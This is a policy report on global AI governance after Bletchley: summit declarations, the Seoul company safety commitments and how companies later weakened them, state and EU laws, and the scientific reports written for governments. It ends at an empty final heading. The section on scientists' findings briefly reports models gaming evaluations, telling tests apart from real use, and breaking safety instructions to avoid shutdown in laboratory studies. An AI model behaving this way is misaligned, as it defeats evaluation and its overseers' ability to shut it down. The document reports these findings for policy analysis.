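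Both signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. When it was released on 21 February 2026, it had the support of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Indian ministry's list at the end of May has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the two organisations, but they seem to have counted the organisations twice. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel are all on the ministry's list.

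The words "safe" and "safety" do not occur in the declaration. Only one sentence, in the passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", comes near the subject of Bletchley: the participants note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley, governments had affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them is especially urgent". The wording is so similar that the later sentence may well be a reworking of the earlier one. If so, the drafters replaced "risks" with "security aspects", removed the reference to actions, and changed "especially urgent" to "important".

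The rest of the text is worded just as carefully. The word "voluntary", which does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration, occurs ten times in about two pages. Participants mostly "take note of" the working groups' products, a phrase that in UN usage signals neither approval nor disapproval. They don't name the next summit or set a task to finish before it.

### Why the safety language weakened

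Later hosts wanted other things from a summit. France had dropped "safety" from the title of its event by May 2024, when the leaders in Seoul wrote that they looked forward to the "AI Action Summit". That was months before the American election, so the Trump administration can't have caused the change. France wanted to attract investment to its AI sector, and CSIS reports that France announced commitments of more than €109 billion. India wanted to discuss how AI could reach farmers, patients and schools, and who controls the computing power behind it. Singh and colleagues put the investment announcements around India's summit at over $200 billion. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

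The number of signatories doesn't explain the wording well either, although each additional government is one more that can object to a sentence. In 2024, ten like-minded governments and the EU produced the vaguest text on severe risk, and a day later a group almost three times as large produced the sharpest. Leaders' texts tend to be short, however, and these leaders knew that their ministers were meeting the next day. Mild wording also failed to win universal support in Paris, where two of the most important governments didn't sign even though the text had dropped its references to severe harm. It may even have been why Britain didn't sign.

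Who signs a declaration seems to matter more than how many sign. The United States signed at Bletchley under Joe Biden and refused to sign in Paris three weeks after Donald Trump took office. In Paris, participants reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. The New Delhi text does not mention the UN, and it promises to respect "national sovereignty". Both would have made it easier for an administration hostile to global governance to sign.

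The renaming of the "Commons" is the best evidence that bargaining also removed the word "safety". An Indian-led working group had proposed the original name, so the host evidently had no strong objection to it. The United States seems most likely to have asked for the change, given what its delegation was saying about safety that week, but none of the published accounts identifies who did. India may not have resisted much, since Singh and colleagues write that it did not push to include safety in the declaration. Britain had already dropped the word from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute shortly after the Paris summit.

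The hosts' priorities explain why the summits stopped being about severe harm from Paris onward. The need to bring back the United States probably explains why even the vocabulary of safety had disappeared by New Delhi. China's presence explains little, because China had already accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023.

### Whether a mild text is worth having

On 20 February, Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The declaration came out the next day with the United States among its signatories. Signing it did not contradict his statement, because the declaration sets up no authority and obliges no one to do anything.

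Its defenders regard that as a strength. Singh and colleagues credit India with balancing divergent approaches to AI and winning the broadest endorsement of any summit in the series. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, had declined to sign the Paris declaration and would very likely have rejected a tougher text in New Delhi. Signing also gives a government a reason to send people to the next meeting, where the subject may be harder. Diplomats on bad terms need some occasions to meet that don't require either side to concede anything first.

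China signed the New Delhi declaration, but DGA Group describes its participation in the summit as relatively low. It also reports that biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events, but that political and industry leaders hardly mentioned them in public discussions. According to DGA Group, the AI safety community was already looking to other venues, including conferences in Singapore and Shanghai where it expected Chinese delegations but no American ones. The United States and China may therefore sign the same declaration while the officials and scientists who could discuss dangerous models meet elsewhere or not at all.

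Critics object that these declarations commit nobody to anything. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the New Delhi declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the American signature showed that it was "AI-industry approved", Free Malaysia Today reported. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) complains more mildly that the declaration's principles lack accountability mechanisms, and looks to the UN's Global Dialogue to supply them. DGA Group saw no concrete progress in New Delhi on standards, benchmarks or model evaluations except the Trusted AI Commons, which had not yet launched publicly.

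Kak is right about the text, though the earlier ones didn't bind anyone either. But the earlier texts described risks in terms that someone could later hold a government to. An opposition politician in Canada or Kenya can ask what the government has done about models that help people make chemical weapons, because its minister recognised that risk in Seoul. The phrase "potential security aspects" seems too vague to support a similar question.

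A summit declaration can influence governments only by embarrassing those that ignore it, so giving up its clearest words seems a substantial loss. The loss will have been worth accepting if American officials, whom India kept in the talks, use later summits to work on severe risks. If they attend mainly to promote American technology, as Kratsios did in New Delhi, the other governments will have gained very little in return.

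### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, followed by the United Arab Emirates. Singh and colleagues expect the emphasis on development to be difficult to reverse, and DGA Group expects participants to want to report progress on the New Delhi initiatives, including the two "Commons". But a host can still change a summit's focus, as France did. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, so either could propose putting severe risks back into the declaration without adopting a new position.

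Civil society groups have their own demands. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* calls on the organisers to hold the substantive talks in public and let these groups help set the agenda, instead of giving them last-day slots in outlying rooms. It also calls for help with visas and travel costs, since Geneva is one of the most expensive cities in the world.

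## Safety promises governments obtained from AI companies

Companies decide whether to build dangerous AI models, so governments have sought safety promises from them directly. On 21 May 2024, the day before ministers in Seoul endorsed their statement on severe risks, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. In their most demanding promise, the companies said they would not build or release a model if they could not keep its risks within limits.

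### What the companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four set out a sequence of decisions for a company to make about its frontier models.

The company starts by assessing a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

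The company then sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. A threshold might be the point at which a model can guide an untrained person through every step of making a nerve agent. The company should explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples, and take input from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". It should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

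Next, the company explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft. It also explains what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

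The other four paragraphs cover improving these methods, staffing and funding them, and reporting progress to the public. Companies can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit in February 2025.

The weakness is that the same company sets the limit, tests the model and decides whether the model has exceeded it. The company can also change the limit, because a clause in the preamble that looked harmless in 2024 lets companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", evolve, provided that they announce the changes and give their reasons.

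### Who published a framework

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA to the list of signatories, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) noted a significant increase in Chinese companies.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tracks the results. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with frameworks as of December 2025, and its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories without one.

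| Result by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one afterwards | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Published another kind of AI governance document | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

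Some of the twelve published their frameworks late. xAI had only a draft at the time of the Paris summit and published the final version in August 2025. NVIDIA was missing from an earlier edition of METR's list. On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 had not fully kept the promise. It named Meta, which had a framework, and Mistral, which did not.

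By June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had still not produced what they promised, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Not all twelve frameworks can be credited to Seoul. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, says that the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. When METR first surveyed the field in August 2024, those three companies were still the only ones whose published commitments had all the main elements.

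The other nine companies are better evidence that the promises had an effect, because they published after promising to. xAI's draft is dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, and the deadline probably explains that date.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba, which never signed, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers. The summit probably sped up publication by companies that already had other reasons to publish.

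### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion and weighted the scores by importance. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

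These marks are low partly because the benchmark is so demanding. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The immaturity of AI safety science therefore can't be the whole explanation. (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The paper discloses this.)

Seoul's thresholds depend on companies defining how much risk they would accept in terms that outsiders could check, but every company scored below 25 per cent on this. Most relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". They did better on procedure, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. However, executives usually make the final decision, and most frameworks hedge their promises to pause with phrases like "may consider".

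Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company with good habits and a thin framework would score badly. A company's practice can also fall short of its documents. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. The final framework, published the next month, omitted these thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and test results), although it had promised to share such results.

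The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, assessed more than the companies' documents. It had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Among the companies with lower grades, those that had signed the Seoul commitments scored about the same as those that had not. xAI and Mistral, which signed, received failing grades, as did DeepSeek, which did not sign. Z.ai, which signed, scored 0.88 out of a possible 4.3, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not, scored 0.87.

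Results varied similarly under an American scheme. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored their public conduct and found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. The Forum publishes guidance on keeping such promises, which may have helped. Its members also include some of the world's richest companies, which can afford staff to write and publish safety documents.

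Companies can also change their frameworks after publishing them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. For example, one version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that accelerate AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. The next version referred only to "historical rates", which leaves outsiders much less to measure against.

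Zhu also checked whether companies had told readers about their changes. Eight revisions came with an explanation, but these explanations did not mention 30 per cent of the material changes, even in general terms. xAI gave no explanation for any of its four revisions, which looks like a clear breach of the Seoul promise to give reasons. These figures are somewhat uncertain because Zhu used language models for much of the coding and no second person coded the changes independently.

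### Anthropic and the promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of the last Seoul promise because it was once the industry's clearest commitment to stop development. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. It set required safeguards for each level of model capability. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

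The policy did influence the company's behaviour. By Anthropic's own account (2026), the need to comply led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated with other safeguards in May 2025. Little of this can be credited to the Seoul commitments, since the policy predates them.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge. The new version separates what the company plans to do whatever other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public but non-binding goals, and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them.

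Anthropic's first reason is that the risk is hard to measure. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

The company also argued that it may be unable to achieve some future safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be providing such help by then, but wrote that they had moved slowly and shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth.

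One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The argument about competitors is strong. If only the most cautious developer stops, less cautious ones will build the same capabilities and the public will be no safer. The measurement argument seems weaker, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has a reason to be more careful. Anthropic says it took the more cautious course in such cases, but it could do that while the safeguards were manageable.

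The Seoul commitments were meant to address the worry about competitors. Rival companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, made the same promise at the same time so that none would have to stop alone. Yet Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention the commitments, and the company apparently took no reassurance from its rivals' promises when deciding whether it could keep its own.

It is less clear that Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments. The promise not to develop or deploy has no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. But it is in paragraph IV, and the preamble allows a company to change its approaches under paragraphs I to VIII if it explains why. Anthropic explained the main change at length but was less thorough about the rest. Zhu counted 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, and Anthropic's account didn't identify 27 of them even by type. One of those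 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The company has published marked-up comparisons for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

On the most natural reading, the text of the promise has a serious defect, because it let Anthropic give up the substance without clearly breaching the wording.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

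Under several frameworks, companies now measure risk against what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets it consider whether a model adds much risk beyond that of models already available. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Each rule is sensible for a single company, since withholding a model achieves little when an equivalent is available. But if every company follows such a rule, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them.

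In June 2026 the US government stopped a frontier model. Days after Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, using an export-control directive and citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The order did not result from a company threshold or a summit.

### The Hiroshima code and the New Delhi promises

In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, G7 leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The code lists eleven actions, including testing models before and after release, reporting their limitations, sharing information about incidents and protecting model weights from theft. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the code among the existing promises that the Seoul commitments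 built on. Unlike the Seoul text, the code doesn't require a company to say in advance what level of risk would make it stop.

The OECD added a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes it easier to compare companies, although the answers are self-reported.

The OECD updated the framework in May 2026. The G7 leaders did not mention it in the texts from their meeting at Évian, France, the following month. The scheme still exists, but a company that skips its next report now has less reason to expect the governments behind the scheme to disapprove.

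At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies also promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve the evaluation of models across languages and cultural contexts. The usage data could help governments see which jobs are changing, which is relevant to systemic risk in the scientists' sense. Testing in more languages also helps somewhat against misuse, because safeguards that work in English can fail in a language with less training data.

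These are useful things to ask for, but neither promise requires a company to hold back a dangerous model.

### Where the promises became law

Some who welcomed the Seoul commitments expected legislation to follow. In the British announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, speaking as xAI's safety adviser, thought they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Laws did follow, though that doesn't show the commitments caused them.

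California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Zhu reports that a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

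The best evidence of a link is in the statute. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces a passage in which California's legislators found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. The passage ties the law to the voluntary frameworks but does not mention a summit. Seoul may still have helped indirectly by increasing the number of companies with frameworks. Twelve had them by the time the law took effect, whereas three would have been weak grounds for calling them an "industry best practice".

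SB 53 has at least changed what companies write. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework. According to Zhu, the framework's promise to justify material updates within 30 days follows the statute almost word for word.

But SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law allowed this as long as the company published the new policy and justified the change. Zhu also found no improvement in how fully companies disclose revisions. In their accounts of three revisions before 2026, companies did not clearly identify 60 per cent of the material changes. For five later revisions, the share was 67 per cent. That is too few revisions to show a trend, but there is no sign yet that having to justify changes has made companies more forthcoming.

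New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic says frameworks like its own helped inform both state laws, and GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for both, though neither credits the Seoul summit. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but GovAI's agreement and the California findings make the claim credible.

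The comparable measure in Illinois is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites. The act is harder to connect to the summits, because by 2026 Illinois legislators had two state laws to copy from.

The EU's duties for the most capable models come from the AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024. That was two months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul commitments can't have produced the Act. They could have influenced the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which followed in July 2025 and sets out how developers can show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and send it each update within five business days. The Code closely resembles the Seoul text, but both also resemble the companies' earlier frameworks, and Anthropic and GovAI trace the European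 rules to those frameworks.

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral had signed the Code. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had declined, the Future of Life Institute reports. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. Mistral can satisfy the Code by giving the AI Office an unpublished framework, but in Seoul it promised to publish one.

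Of these rules, the Code also comes closest to Seoul's last promise. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it from the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

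## Scientific assessments written for governments

A government that wants to regulate frontier models or check a company's promises has to know what the models can do, but most of the people who know work for the companies. Two groups of scientists try to narrow that gap by summarizing published research in a form any ministry can use. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026. The other, the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

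### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley asked for the report, and the British government commissioned it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, and the Crown owns the copyright. Britain therefore probably pays for much of the work.

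Other governments take part by nominating advisers. Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities and research institutes. They send early drafts to outside specialists, then a full draft to companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and the governments' nominees. The writers decide which comments to accept. Governments can argue against a sentence but can't remove it, and the same is true of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all reviewed the 2026 edition.

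The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) includes China in its list of nominating countries, but not the United States. Shortly before the New Delhi summit, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back this edition after backing the first. The content probably didn't suffer much, because American academics helped write it and American companies commented on it. The loss is political, because the government with the most power over the leading developers has no stake in the findings.

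The second edition is also narrower than the first. It left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, in the expectation that the UN's Panel would cover the broader concerns.

### How the UN appointed its Panel

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the rules for the Panel. The Assembly adopted it without a vote in August 2025, so no government had to go on record against the Panel at that stage.

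The resolution asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 experts for the Assembly to appoint for three years. Governments could nominate people, and he had to give these nominations "due consideration". He could choose no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality. Staff from the UN's telecommunications agency, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The final list covers 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

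On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on that list. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer reports that the United States also objected to the selection process as "nontransparent".

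Ukraine supported the Panel but complained that its Russian member had close links with Russian institutions, including a managing role at a leading state-owned bank. At the same meeting, China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain asked the new members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

The Panel's members first met in March and had to finish their report before the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Ressa said they wrote the text in about a month and a half. Three people paid by the United Nations University helped draft and edit it, taking instructions on content from the Panel. Officials from several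 UN agencies served as rapporteurs.

Governments cannot change the text of the Panel's annual report. They receive it at the Global Dialogue and can question the co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year. They also did not give the Panel its own budget. The resolution offers support "within existing resources" and encourages donations, which donors must make public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, gave money or help in kind. The secretariat acknowledged that the Panel could not have done its work without their help.

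### What the scientists found

Both groups found that AI capabilities were still improving quickly. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also called capabilities "jagged", because a system that answers expert-level science questions can still miscount the objects in a picture.

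The UN's Panel relied more on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, it rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to around 95 per cent. Such scores can overstate a model's ability if its training data included the answers. They also stop being informative once every good model gets nearly everything right, as is now happening on GPQA.

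The Panel's cybersecurity evidence is harder to discount, because it concerns flaws in software that people use. Advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. After Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, began using such models, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. These results emerged within months of the second Safety Report.

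Methods for controlling AI systems have not kept up. Bengio and colleagues reported that models exploit loopholes in evaluations and increasingly tell tests apart from real use. A developer could therefore fail to find a model's dangerous ability before release. The Panel's summary is blunter: "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." It cites laboratory studies in which models broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Those studies show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

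The Panel considered several partial remedies. Researchers can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this only helps if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. They can also train a second program on the model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. Outsiders can't do that with a closed model unless the developer gives them deeper access. Adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically help. The Panel would assign people to decisions that involve a lot of uncertainty or ethical judgment, and to work that no machine can yet check.

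In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries together had 10 per cent. Secret clusters could change these figures. Companies built 91 per cent of that year's notable models. The Panel concluded that most governments depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt, and that a supplier could coerce them by threatening to withdraw computing power.

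The Panel is least informative about weapons. Its members wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Resolution 79/325 bars them from military matters, and they took this to exclude chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military domain. The thematic briefs they have proposed so far cover subjects such as child safety, the environment and financial markets. None is specifically about weapons or loss of control, though the list is open-ended.

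### When the evidence may come too late

Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change faster than researchers can study them, so a government that waits for clear evidence may get it only after the harm has occurred. At the Panel's launch, Bengio gave the example of labour studies, which take one or two years while the models keep improving. Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological risk had the same problem.

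Bengio and colleagues also warn that acting early can entrench measures that don't work. The dilemma therefore favours measures that a government can easily reverse, such as requiring companies to report incidents, but it doesn't necessarily favour strict rules. It also makes it reasonable to prepare for several futures at once. Bengio told reporters that AI progress could stall within a month or continue exponentially, according to a United Nations transcript of the launch.

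The two reports are only partly independent, so their agreement gives governments less confirmation than two separate assessments would. The Panel cites the Safety Report as its source for the evidence dilemma. Bengio leads both groups, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the Panel. This overlap saved time and may partly explain how the Panel finished so fast.

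### Why the Panel won't recommend policies

At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel hadn't said whether an international body should examine models before release. The question was topical because the American government had just lifted its suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role.

The resolution supports him, since it calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Bengio also defended the rule on its merits, arguing that people can agree on what is true while wanting different things, and that the truth gets distorted when scientists negotiate over both at once. He expected recommendations to politicise the Panel and damage its ability to present evidence. Governments can use the Global Dialogue to argue about what they want. Ressa added that a report without recommendations can be used in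 Washington, Beijing and Manila.

A reporter from the news agency AFP was skeptical. She said the UN's climate panel had spent decades describing the science, but this hadn't worked, so some of its experts had turned to campaigning. Bengio answered that he, Ressa and many of their colleagues take part in policy debates outside the Panel.

Evidence and advice are hard to separate in practice. The members of the United Nations panel wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and that the most urgent change in governance is to regulate the design of persuasive systems instead of moderating individual pieces of content. Both statements look like recommendations. The members also called a UN-based platform for talks between developers and governments "one promising option", a conclusion that favors the panel's own institution.

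The rule still seems sensible for a body that serves both Washington and Beijing, but it doesn't prevent the Panel from comparing options. Its members could have set out what an international testing body would need, such as access to model weights and enough qualified staff, and what it could and couldn't detect. That would have answered most of the Al Jazeera reporter's question.

### Doubts about the Panel's independence

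The main published criticism is Tech Policy Press's *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, which argues that the Panel has not shown that it is independent of either industry or states. States created the Panel, appointed its members from the Secretary-General's shortlist, and receive its reports at their own conference. Unless the Panel demonstrates its independence, the article argues, it is hard to distinguish from the many interest groups already trying to influence AI governance.

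This criticism is a little unfair where states are concerned. Members serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. They also told governments things that some won't have welcomed, such as that tighter state control of the media may skew what AI models say about a country.

The criticism is stronger when applied to industry. Some members come from the private sector, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, and a promise to refuse instructions does not cover salaries, research grants or shares. Members must declare such interests, but the resolution does not require the declarations to be published, although it does require donations to be. The preliminary report lists members by country but not by employer, so it does not help a reader assess Ukraine's complaint about the Russian member, or a similar complaint about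 someone from an American company.

The text also doesn't explain how members settled their disagreements, which Britain had asked them to make public. They wrote only that it reflects a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa went further at the launch, calling the contents the minimum that all members agreed on.

Two other critiques, both in Tech Policy Press, concern the report's framing. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that choosing what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political act, however balanced the analysis. That is true, but it applies to every such assessment, including the climate panel's. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objects that the Panel defines AI without mentioning the people and companies that create it. The definition does omit them, but the report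 later discusses at length how much power a few companies have.

The Panel does not seem to have answered these critics directly. The United Nations had already called the Panel's members "independent of any government, company or institution" when it announced the report. The critics want evidence of that independence, and publishing the declarations of interest would be a better reply than asserting it.

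### The comparison with the climate panel

People often compare the Panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. The biggest difference is who approves the text. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but government delegates must agree on the wording of each summary for policymakers line by line. The IPCC's plenary of all member states also sets the rules for preparing reports and handling conflicts of interest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The resolution on the AI Panel requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it does not specify how to decide the Panel's rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on detailed principles.

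Bengio gave the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries as a reason to keep governments away from the AI Panel's text. Speed is another reason, because the IPCC takes roughly six or seven years to complete a full set of assessments. On that schedule, an assessment begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would still be unfinished. The AI Panel published less than five months after the Assembly appointed it. If governments had needed to approve the text line by line, the United States could have delayed it, and its vote in February suggests that it might have.

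Under the slower procedure, however, a minister whose own delegates approved a summary can't easily dismiss it later, and negotiators can quote it to each other as common ground. No government has approved any of the AI Panel's report, and its opening disclaimer says it doesn't represent the UN's views either. The same is true of the Safety Report.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise. An advisory council would have reviewed and annotated the annual report, and working groups would have published updates twice a year in the meantime. Objections could then have appeared beside the text without delaying it much, and readers would have learned which governments disputed which findings. That looks better than the present arrangement, in which a government can ignore the report without giving a reason.

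### What governments have done with the reports

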